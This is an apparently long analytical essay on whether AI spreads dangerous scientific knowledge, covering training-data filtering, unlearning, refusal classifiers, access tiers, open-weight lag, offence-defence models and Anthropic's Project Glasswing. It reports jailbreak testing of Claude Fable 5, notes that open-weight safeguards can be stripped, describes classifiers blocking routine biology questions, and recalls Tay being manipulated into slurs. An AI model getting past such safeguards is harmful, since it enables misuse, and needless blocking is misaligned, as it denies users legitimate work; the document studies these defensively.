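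AI probably helps people with scientific training more than complete beginners, because trained people can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists had used Claude for biological research with possible uses in weapons. The cases do not establish that any of the scientists meant harm, but they show that trained people already use AI systems for this kind of work. In terms of Sotos's model, AI may so far have done more to raise the chance of success among people who were already nearly capable than to make millions of novices capable. If so, the danger is smaller than the most alarming forecasts suggest, but trials with novices miss much of it.

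### How long the barriers may last

AI can probably produce ideas faster than scientists can test them. King describes systems that search the literature, generate hypotheses and propose experiments. A computer can do this quickly, but living cells grow no faster than before. The bottleneck in laboratory science may therefore be moving from thinking to experiments, as one would expect from Nielsen's caveats about ASI.

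Automation could ease that bottleneck. King helped build Adam, a robot system that in the 2000s formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose and ran experiments, and revised its conclusions. Laboratories that he calls self-driving now choose, run and analyse experiments within a limited field. He argues that machines can already do each part of scientific work and that the remaining problem is joining the parts. But OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, reports that models still fall short on some of the 100 ordinary laboratory tasks in its new test. It introduces the test because raw results are often ambiguous in ways that published charts are not.

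The barriers will probably not all fall at once. The need for routine manual skill is the most likely to go, because a robot that can follow instructions could do the work. Testing would become faster for anyone with access to an automated laboratory. Controlled materials would stay almost as hard to get as they are now. Laboratory owners could also check who uses their robots and for what, at least while automated laboratories remain expensive and few, but a state with its own laboratories would not face this check.

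Nobody has a good estimate of how long this will take. The best available evidence on hands-on work comes from a trial of models that are more than a year old. Repeating that trial with current models would be more informative than another round of exam questions. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials with more capable models. Scientists have good reason to want more automation, because it would let them test possible new medicines sooner, but it would also weaken one of the main barriers to biological weapons.

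## Whether dangerous knowledge can be separated from useful knowledge

As practical barriers to misuse weaken, preventing misuse will depend more on whether AI developers can give people useful knowledge while withholding the dangerous part. Nielsen thinks a developer can do this for one system, at least briefly, but he does not expect developers to manage it for every system people build.

Nielsen's reason is that facts about reality, such as how a protein behaves, are the same in every laboratory, whereas the boundary of dangerous knowledge depends on agreement and no experiment can settle it. He expects armies, many open-source groups and idealists who value truth for its own sake to draw that boundary differently from companies that sell consumer products. Other developers can also reuse the techniques behind a well-behaved model to build a less restricted one more cheaply. He therefore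 calls alignment "intrinsically an unstable situation, ripe for proliferation".

The more developers there are, the less likely they are all to adopt a safeguard. Suppose each developer able to build a powerful model has a 90 per cent chance of adopting it, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them adopt it is 73 per cent with three developers, 35 per cent with ten and 12 per cent with twenty. Universal adoption is therefore more likely while very few organisations can afford to build the most capable models, and becomes less likely as costs fall. Governments could improve these odds by requiring every developer to adopt the same safeguard.

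Developers already draw the line in different places. Reflection filtered personal data and sexual content out of the training data for its Beam model, but left filters designed for individual harms to future models. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Kimi models, measured how well Kimi K3.1 Pro could write working exploits and deliberately reduced that ability before releasing the weights. This counts somewhat against Nielsen, because it shows that a company planning to give a model away may still not aim for as much capability as possible. People who disagree about the boundary may agree about the worst cases, but one capable developer who doesn't is enough to make the knowledge available.

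Some people will also resist safeguards on principle. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, points out that a technique for removing dangerous material from training data can also remove historical events or political viewpoints. Anyone who filters or manipulates public data can affect other developers' models without those developers knowing.

### Leaving dangerous material out

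The most direct way to keep a language model from learning a subject is to leave that subject out of its training text. The Arc Institute did something similar with Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from about 128,000 genomes. It excluded all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. Nielsen accepts that this worked in a narrow sense, since the model treats real human viruses as biologically implausible and does extremely badly at generating them.

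The exclusion also removed useful knowledge. Gene therapy companies have a good commercial reason to want a model that knows about viruses that can enter human cells. Nielsen says the exclusion "isn't a serious approach to safety". That seems too harsh for the model as Arc released it, but he is right that most of the demand for the missing knowledge comes from people who want to cure diseases.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compares the same kind of model trained with viral proteins and with them filtered out. As the unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, they became better at predicting how mutations affect a protein. The filtered models improved 99 per cent as much on non-viral proteins, but only 36 per cent as much on viral ones (95 per cent confidence interval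 13 to 60). The filter therefore mainly limited performance on viral proteins, and it had more effect on larger models.

The loss was also uneven, since most of the lost ability to predict mutations concerned a single family of viruses, and the filter made almost no difference for some other families. An average across families can therefore make a filter look more protective than it is. Maiwald and colleagues also stress that they measured ability with viral proteins in general, and that no benchmark yet converts such scores into a risk of harm.

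The best-known test on language models is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers filtered training documents, aiming for models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons but were otherwise normal. A search for listed terms let more than 90 per cent of the documents through. In the more selective version of the filter, a small AI classifier then determined which of the flagged documents from the last stage of training to remove. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

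The resulting models, with 6.9 billion parameters, did no better than chance on one test of the unwanted knowledge, in which they judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. They did better on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for answering them. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated ability. The filtering also withstood deliberate tampering more than ten times as well as the best methods that developers apply after training. But the models were far weaker than today's best, and the test covered factual knowledge rather than the ability to use it.

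Removing whole documents from training data also discards a lot of harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the rest of biology. Removing tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, with less damage to biology. An unfiltered model could have matched the medical ability of their largest token-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed documents, the figure was about one-thirtieth.

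The experiment also shows that a broad filter removes useful knowledge. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and their answers to ordinary health questions were about ten times less likely to be correct, so a company could not sell such a model to hospitals. A narrower filter would keep more of the useful knowledge, but would require better judgement about which sentences to remove. Casper and Mindermann call filtering experiments expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback, because developers have to train a model before they learn whether they removed the right material.

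### Removing knowledge after training

Developers could avoid that delay by training a model on everything and then removing unwanted knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. In one leading method, circuit breaking, they train the model further so that dangerous text scrambles its internal activity while harmless text produces the usual activity. O'Brien and colleagues found that this worked about as well as filtering as long as nobody tampered with the model. It also impaired the model's ability to use dangerous information supplied in the question. Filtering cannot do this, though a person who already has the information needs the model less.

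Unlearning is less durable because training on a huge range of text builds overlapping abilities, so no subject is stored in a separate place that a developer can cut out. Later adjustments tend to suppress an ability without destroying it. Rathi and Radford conclude that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it. Anyone with enough skill can remove the safeguards on an open-weight model, including those developers create by filtering.

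### Refusals and classifiers

A company that keeps its model's weights private has more options, because every request passes through its computers. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and it can run classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for misuse and stop the main model from answering. The model keeps all its knowledge, so the protection depends on how well the classifiers recognise dangerous requests.

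In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, in which a rival uses a model's answers to train another. When a classifier flags a request, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user is told about the switch. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

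That average combines fields that were affected very differently. Anthropic deliberately sent most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker model, so a biologist met the classifiers constantly, while a programmer might never have noticed them. Before Anthropic loosened the classifiers in August, Silicon Canals reported that they caught routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer. Anthropic said it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner.

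In early tests, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past Fable 5's safeguards on almost any request, and found none. Another tester made single requests for help with cyberattacks, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. But the AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can catch attackers before they do much. This is realistic for a company that can monitor its users and close their accounts, but nobody can do that when people run a model on their own machines.

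### Access limited by user

Classifiers assess the request, but the same request can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. Anthropic therefore reserves Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, for selected cyberdefenders and biologists. Those it admits regain the useful ability. Everyone else has to apply and wait or use the more restricted model, and researchers without a well-known employer may find it hardest to prove they are trustworthy. Users of both models also lose some privacy because Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days to look for attacks.

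A vetting scheme is harder to test than a filter. Someone who means harm may have real qualifications, as some of Aum Shinrikyo's recruits did, and an honest scientist's account can be stolen. But even imperfect vetting greatly reduces the number of people with access, and that number has a large effect on the risk of an attack.

Access limits would be more secure if the version for the general public lacked the dangerous knowledge altogether, but training a separate model for each kind of user is very expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a cheaper method in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. During training, they direct most of what the network learns about each sensitive subject into its own small module, which they can later switch off. They tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. Switching these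 four modules on or off gives 16 versions of the model from one training run, whereas filtering the training data would take a separate run for each version.

With a module switched off, the model performed much like one that had never seen the data. This held for models of up to 5 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. If the method also works at the larger size, it would solve much of the problem for companies that keep their weights private, but it would not stop a developer from releasing every module.

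### When a model can work out what nobody taught it

All filtering assumes that a model will not know what it has not read. This is doubtful even for small models. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from short French phrases quoted in English documents. Subjects also overlap, as dangerous biology does with ordinary biology. In one test, Roland and colleagues trained a model on children's stories but withheld those about deadlines. The model still did as well on deadline stories as an unfiltered model that had completed 65 per cent of its training, presumably because they have a lot in common with other stories.

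A more capable model could work out facts that had been filtered out of its training data. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how changes to a harmless virus used in gene therapy would affect the assembly of its outer shell. It had not trained them for this task, and the correct answers were unpublished. Mythos-class models still did better than specialised protein models. This shows that a model can be good at a task whose answers it has never seen. But it is only one example, and these models had read a great deal of biology, so it does not show that they could reconstruct a whole field that a filter had removed.

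This is a serious problem for filtering as an answer to Nielsen's argument, which is mostly about discovery. No document described the symmetry that Claude Mythos Preview found in the HAWK signature scheme, so no filter could have removed it. A developer could have excluded all cryptography from the training data, but then the model would not have helped with security either.

Some evidence, however, suggests that dangerous knowledge can be separated from useful knowledge. When Maiwald and colleagues removed some families of viruses from the training data, the models mostly lost ability with those families and did not make up for it with what they had learned from others. In all these experiments, filtering also had more effect on larger models. But none of these models could reason at length as the best models now do, so the trend may not continue.

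A model that reasons well still has to find out which of its ideas are true. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that computers can now predict millions of new crystal structures, but that checking them takes heavy computation and laboratory work. Much of what a biology filter removes is a record of past experiments. Without that record, a model might produce a long list of plausible answers that its user would have to test.

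Suppose a filter leaves someone with 1,000 equally likely possibilities, only one of which is right, and each test takes a week. Testing them one at a time would take almost ten years on average. If a better model could narrow the list to ten, testing would take between five and six weeks on average. The filter causes a long delay in the first case and a very short one in the second, even though it kept the answer out of the model in both. In software, where a test may take seconds, even the long list would be only a minor obstacle, so filtering is likely to stay useful longer in biology than in computer security.

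### How much time this buys

As long as only closed models have a dangerous ability, their developers can restrict it with classifiers and access limits. Those safeguards no longer contain the ability once someone releases a comparable open-weight model, unless its developer has effectively filtered the ability out. The lag between closed and open-weight models is therefore a rough measure of how long safeguards on closed models can contain a dangerous ability.

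Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depend on what people compare. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days that open-weight models take to reach scores that closed models reached earlier. Epoch AI uses its own index, which combines many benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, separates tests with public questions from those with private questions. The newsletter Interconnects, in *What comes next with open models*, gives a range for the whole history of open models.

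| Comparison | Lag behind the best closed models | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon's Ergo, 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
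| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open models throughout their history | 6 to 18 months | Interconnects |

The shortest figures probably understate the lag in dangerous abilities. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, which may be why the lag looks longer on tests with private questions. Closed companies also have stronger models they have not released, so the time between when an ability first appears and when it becomes generally available is longer than the table shows.

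The lag also changes with every release. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index of general ability when it came out in October. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. A few weeks earlier, the best open-weight model had been 12 points behind. Within weeks of the October release, companies with closed models had released better ones again.

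Companies want to lengthen the lag by preventing distillation. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, notes that Moonshot improved its model even after American companies strengthened their defences, and takes this as evidence that Chinese progress does not depend on copying. This is some evidence, but nobody knows how much faster Moonshot would have progressed without those defences. If rivals can make progress through their own research, blocking distillation can only slow them.

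Mythos Preview dates from April 2026. If open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, some should have come close to its hacking ability by about early November. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a result from late October that fits this estimate, in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before the fixes had reached users. This is only part of what Mythos Preview could do, but the work used to require a skilled person.

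Nielsen's claim that safeguards do not hold across all developers is therefore well supported for periods of years. For periods of months, safeguards hold fairly well, and their supporters often want no more than that. A delay gives defenders time to prepare, and a few months can be enough to repair a known flaw in a program, though not to replace the encryption in every device. Each new ability brings a new delay, but the delays don't add up. If open-weight models stay six months behind, the world has six months to prepare for each danger, even if many arrive at once.

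Filtering can extend this time if the developers of the best open-weight models adopt it. The extra delay lasts until one of them releases an equally capable model without the filter, or until someone restores what the filter removed. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models themselves or to the data that would fill the gap. Such controls look more promising for new and specialised data than for facts already in thousands of libraries.

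### The case for openness

Discouraging or banning the release of powerful open-weight models could lengthen the delay much more, but it would have real drawbacks. O'Brien and colleagues, who want better safeguards, also value open models because they make research more transparent and spread power more widely. Their own experiments depended on openness, and they released their models so that others could study the effects of filtering. Open-weight models are also cheap. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes the Chinese ones as drastically cheaper to use than their American rivals. The lower price matters to the many people and countries that could not otherwise afford such tools.

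Nielsen is "somewhat reluctantly" in favour of open frontier models, despite his worries about proliferation, because outsiders can test them much more aggressively. Companies mostly test closed models themselves or give limited access to evaluators who want to stay on good terms with them. He also thinks, with low confidence, that openness keeps power from concentrating in a few AI companies, though he concedes that it still favours people with technical skill. If he is right that safeguards will fail anyway, restricting open models would delay proliferation only briefly while giving those companies more power.

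That argument is convincing for most abilities, because a mistake with an open model usually does limited harm and many people can help correct it. It is much weaker for an ability that could help someone kill millions of people. Nobody can recall a model once others have copied it, whereas a company that waits too long can still release it. A developer could first offer a new model only through its own service, let outsiders test it thoroughly, and publish the weights if the results are reassuring. This would give up some of the benefits of openness for a few months but keep the option of not publishing at all.

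## Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

If safeguards only delay the spread of dangerous knowledge, the outcome depends on what defenders can do in the meantime. They can use the same understanding and the same AI as attackers, which Nielsen considers the best sceptical reply to his argument. Societies have mostly allowed innovation and dealt with problems as they arose, and in future they will have ASI to help. He expects this approach to work well in the short term, but doubts that institutions can keep pace once AI speeds up the discovery of new dangers.

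### How the balance shifts

The offence-defence balance compares how hard it is to cause a harm with how hard it is to prevent or withstand it. Military scholars often express it as a ratio of spending. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, object that a fixed ratio ignores how much the two sides spend in total. A country that can afford to wall off only half its border gains little, because an invader can go around the wall. With twice the money, the country could wall off the whole border. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that when both sides invest more, the attacker often benefits at first and the defender benefits later.

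They model this for software. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. The attacker finds *A* flaws and the defender finds *D*. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is *A* × (1 − *D*/*N*). With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, this number rises to 25 when each side finds half the flaws, then falls to zero when each finds them all.

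The model assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the search. It also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides used similar AI tools, they would tend to find the same flaws, which would favour the defender.

A more important simplification is treating a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender finds it, when in practice someone still has to fix it. If only a share *f* of the flaws defenders find are fixed before attackers can use them, the formula becomes *A* × (1 − *fD*/*N*), which can give a very different result.

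| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable by the attacker if defenders fix all they find | Usable if they fix 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.7 |
| 50 | 25 | 42.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 65.7 |
| 100 | 0 | 70 |

In this version, more searching eventually helps defenders only if their fixes come in time for more than half of what they find. Otherwise, giving both sides better search tools keeps helping the attacker.

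Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, offers some reassurance, arguing that new technology seldom shifts the balance much and pointing to death rates in conflict, which show no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that conflict deaths do not measure the balance. This is right, because deaths also depend on how often people choose to fight. For example, nuclear weapons made it much easier to destroy a city, but deterrence has kept states from using them again since 1945.

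### Why software is easier to defend than people

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined when publishing research helps defenders more than attackers. Publication helps attackers more if they would not have made the discovery themselves and can apply it. It helps defenders more if a good remedy exists and they can spread it cheaply.

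Computer security often meets the second condition. When a researcher reports a flaw, the developer can write a patch that millions of machines can install over the internet, so security researchers generally publish flaws after giving developers time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that the same practice suits other fields.

A weakness in the body's defences may have no remedy, and if scientists do find one, they have to test it on people, manufacture it and distribute it. Publishing the weakness may therefore inform attackers years before it protects anyone.

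Defenders can also protect against software attacks more completely than against biological ones. A program has a finite number of flaws, and fixing one usually stops every attack that depends on it. But there are far too many possible pathogens for defenders to make a separate vaccine for each, so they would do better with measures that work against many at once, such as cleaner indoor air.

### How long defenders are exposed

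Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of faster research. Suppose attackers and defenders learn of a weakness on the same day. Attackers take 60 days to develop an attack. Defenders take 30 days to find a fix and another 180 to deploy it, so attackers have 150 days to strike.

| | Attack ready | Fix deployed | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Day 60 | Day 210 | 150 days |
| Research ten times faster | Day 6 | Day 183 | 177 days |
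| Research and deployment ten times faster | Day 6 | Day 21 | 15 days |

In the second row, AI helps both sides' research equally, but the defenders end up worse off because they save 27 days while the attackers save 54. Exposure in this example stays close to the 180 days that deployment takes, however fast research becomes, so only faster deployment reduces it substantially.

Faster research lengthens exposure here because the attack takes longer to develop than the fix takes to find. In other cases it can shorten exposure. If finding the fix took 300 days, which may be closer to the situation with a new disease, making research ten times faster would cut exposure from 420 days to 204. Most of that remaining time would still be spent on deployment.

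Defenders can also start earlier. In the second row, giving them the AI 180 days before attackers get it would remove the exposure. Epoch AI estimates roughly the same lag, six to seven months, between closed and open-weight models in cybersecurity.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to give defenders such a head start when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names 11 outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

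Anthropic has since widened access. In August, it began letting business customers have Mythos 5 scan their code without giving them the model itself, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). In October, it moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme that has three levels of access and takes applications from security professionals.

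An update from 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had already used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Companies could often fix flaws in their own code quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, and businesses using the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

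Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scans this code itself and publishes running totals of reported and patched flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the totals for May, and the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026) gives those for November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
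| Candidates the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Although the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, the backlog tripled. Anthropic says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but people first have to confirm that it is real, judge how serious it is and write a report, which also takes time. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Even when a patch exists, users may not have installed it, and the dashboard does not count installations.

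Critics think the results are worse than this. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings, with 15 added since September. The security expert Bruce Schneier also noticed in June that almost nothing had been patched, and in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) he complained that Anthropic had withheld the details needed to check its claims.

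*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains much of the disagreement about the numbers. VulnCheck's 217 are entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft fixed in their own products. VulnCheck also compares fixes with all the candidates, most of which nobody has reviewed. The 12 per cent in the table is a fairer measure of how well maintainers are keeping up, though it still shows them falling behind.

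The quality of the reports is also a problem. Outside firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only about a sixth of the total. Anthropic now sends many reports without an independent check, including to maintainers who ask for everything. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the maintainer of curl examined 34 reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. Sending unchecked reports speeds up disclosure partly by leaving the checking to maintainers who are already overloaded.

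So far attackers seem to have made little use of these flaws. VulnCheck tracked 442 published vulnerabilities that Anthropic had discovered and found evidence that attackers had exploited two. This is reassuring, but the count excludes attacks that nobody has noticed and flaws that remain secret. VulnCheck also lists more than 1,600 findings as duplicates and expects that other people will increasingly find the same flaws first. This helps if those people are defenders, but it also suggests that an attacker with a similar model would find many of the flaws still in the backlog.

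Glasswing helped defenders, especially large companies with staff to fix their own code. It also supports the lesson of the invented example, since finding flaws became much easier and checking and repairing them became the bottleneck. AI may speed up those steps too. Models can already propose patches, and a model that reliably tested its own findings would save maintainers a lot of work. It may be harder to get users to install patches faster. For example, many organisations will take years to move to post-quantum encryption, even though the replacement methods exist.

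### What fire safety costs

Nielsen uses fire to answer people who doubt that something cheap and easy can cause immense destruction. One person can start a fire at no cost, and it may kill many people and do millions or even billions of dollars in damage. He cites a National Fire Protection Association estimate that fire cost the United States about 1.9 per cent of its GDP in 2014, with $273 billion for protection and $55 billion in losses, or about five dollars on protection for every dollar lost.

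Most of the protection against fire comes from building materials, fire codes and alarms, which are so familiar that people hardly notice them. Nielsen contrasts these measures with trying to make matches safe, which he likens to building aligned AI.

The contrast is slightly overstated, because manufacturers did develop safety matches, which light only on a prepared surface and so prevent some accidents. But they offer little protection against arson, because any match that can light a stove can also light a curtain.

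Fire is evidence for both sides. Nielsen's critics can fairly stress that it shows a society can live with a cheap and destructive technology that is available to everyone. But protection against fire is expensive, and people developed it over millennia, often after a city had burned down. Fires are also mostly local, so survivors can learn from one and rebuild, but people might not get a second chance with a technology that could kill most of humanity.

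Protection could also be too expensive. If protecting against some new danger cost ten times as much as fire does, it would take 19 per cent of GDP; at about 53 times, it would take all of GDP. These multiples are illustrative, since the cost of protection need not rise in proportion to the danger. Nielsen argues that protection is not guaranteed to stay affordable, and that failure in a single domain could be enough.

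### Growth and the risk of extinction

Economists have asked how much danger is worth accepting for faster growth, and whether faster growth might make people safer. Their models use a hazard rate, the chance of a catastrophe per unit of time. If the hazard rate is a constant *δ* per year, the chance of surviving *T* years is e^(−*δT*).

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a planner who decides how long to use a powerful but dangerous AI. In the main illustration, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction. The planner weighs the extra consumption against the value of life. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States today is worth about six times annual consumption.

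At the start, a year of AI adds 10 per cent to consumption but leads to the loss of 1 per cent of a year of life. A year of life is worth six years' consumption, so the loss is equivalent to 6 per cent of consumption and the planner goes ahead. As people grow richer, an additional year of life becomes worth more relative to additional consumption. The planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the gain and the loss are then equal.

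How long the planner uses AI depends on how quickly extra consumption adds less to well-being. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount (logarithmic utility), the planner uses AI for 40 years. Consumption rises about 55-fold, but the chance of survival is only 67 per cent. If the benefit of extra consumption falls faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), the planner stops after about four and a half years, with consumption 57 per cent higher and a chance of survival of about 96 per cent.

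A modest change in an assumption about preferences thus cuts the chance of extinction from one in three to one in 23. Jones also considers AI that cures diseases as well as raising incomes. People then accept much more existential risk, because they are trading one threat to their lives against another. The model shows what the decision depends on, but the 1 per cent risk is an assumption, and the planner can reduce it only by stopping the use of AI. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added the option of a pause and, after correcting an error in his code, found that pausing is sometimes best.

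In *Existential risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) model a world where people can spend on safety and the hazard rate changes with technology. They find that faster progress may raise the hazard rate in the short run but typically lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, partly because civilisation spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. Richer people also have less use for extra consumption and a more valuable future to protect, so they give up more for safety. Under the best policy, the hazard rate first rises and then falls as technology advances. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve for pollution in economics.

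The first reason applies to what *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) calls state risk, the risk of being at a certain level of technology, as when countries hold nuclear stockpiles. Transition risk comes from moving to a new level, as when an unprecedented experiment might go wrong. Suppose a civilisation has to get through a dangerous stretch of technology that takes 100 years at the normal pace.

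| Kind of risk and pace | Yearly hazard | Years | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind, normal pace | 0.5% | 100 | 61% |
| State risk, twice as fast | 0.5% | 50 | 78% |
| Transition risk, twice as fast | 1% | 50 | 61% |
| Transition risk, twice as fast, and haste makes each step 50% riskier | 1.5% | 50 | 47% |

Faster progress therefore lowers total risk if most of the danger comes from the state of technology and a safer state lies ahead. It doesn't change total risk if each new step carries a fixed risk, and it raises total risk if haste makes the steps more dangerous. AI-driven discovery involves both state and transition risks. A recipe for ruin would be a continuing state risk once people had found it, but finding it would be a transition, and finding it sooner would not make it less dangerous.

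Even for state risk, the result depends on defences speeding up along with everything else. In the exposure example, making research and deployment ten times faster cuts exposure to each danger from 150 days to 15, much as the model predicts. When only research speeds up, exposure to each danger rises by 18 per cent. The dangers also arrive closer together, so defenders have to deal with several at once, as open-source maintainers are doing now.

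The second reason, that wealth leads people to buy more safety, depends on how well societies make decisions. The best policy in the model is the one a single well-informed planner would choose, but in reality rival states and companies decide how much to spend on safety, and each bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe. Rich societies pay for protection against dangers they understand, as fire codes show, but they may not do so for a danger they have never experienced. In an earlier version of the paper, Aschenbrenner also found that catastrophe may be impossible to avert if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and returns to research diminish rapidly. If so, faster growth would not be enough to make civilisation safe, even with the best policy.

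## Whether alignment research speeds up dangerous capability

If AI exposes dangers faster than defenders can prepare for them, anything that speeds up AI adds to the risk. Nielsen thinks alignment research speeds it up. Alignment makes a model behave well enough to sell, sales pay for more capable models, and more capable models make dangerous technologies easier to find. The same process does little to protect anyone from those technologies, because no customer pays to prevent them.

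### Safety that customers pay for

Companies have good reason to make sure a toaster doesn't electrocute its owner. Nielsen calls this market-supplied safety. In *Which Future?* he argues that it works well when customers suffer the harm quickly and can see where it came from. His main example is air travel, where deaths per passenger have fallen roughly 50-fold in 50 years. He once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what single change he would make if he could change anything. The man said he would turn the seats to face backwards, which would be very slightly safer, but passengers hate it. Nielsen takes this as a sign of how much safety the market already supplies. It also shows that the market may not supply safety measures that customers dislike.

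Markets supply much less safety when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos and cigarettes, or falls on people other than the customer, as with air pollution. Harm from dangerous technologies that people discover with AI could have both features. A company will happily take credit for a drug that its model helped to design, but Nielsen doubts that it will take responsibility if someone else later uses the same know-how to cause harm.

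Alignment often prevents harm that customers would notice at once. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and users quickly taught it to repeat racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. Nielsen thinks this failure helped push OpenAI and Anthropic to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to judge its own answers against written principles. He believes nearly all the alignment work at the leading companies also serves their business goals.

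He also describes a feedback loop in which companies train more alignment researchers, whose work helps sell more AI, which pays for still more alignment researchers. He likens this to paying every aspiring swimmer enormous sums to do bicep curls, which train only the arms. Each swimmer has a good reason to accept, but the sport gets worse.

Nielsen therefore suggests that people ask whether their work makes AI companies more central and powerful, or builds capacity more widely across society, especially for governance and defence. He thinks the second is nearly always the better choice for an additional person.

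This question is useful for working out who gains power, but less reliable for judging what makes people safer. Project Glasswing, for example, helped many organisations repair their software but also made them more dependent on Anthropic. Nielsen admits a similar difficulty in his own work, because even people who build defences outside the companies will increasingly need the companies' AI.

### The dispute over human feedback

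The best test case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer. Developers commonly model the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)), where *r*_A and *r*_B are the two scores. Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 per cent. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. The simplest alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which the language model learns to imitate examples of good answers.

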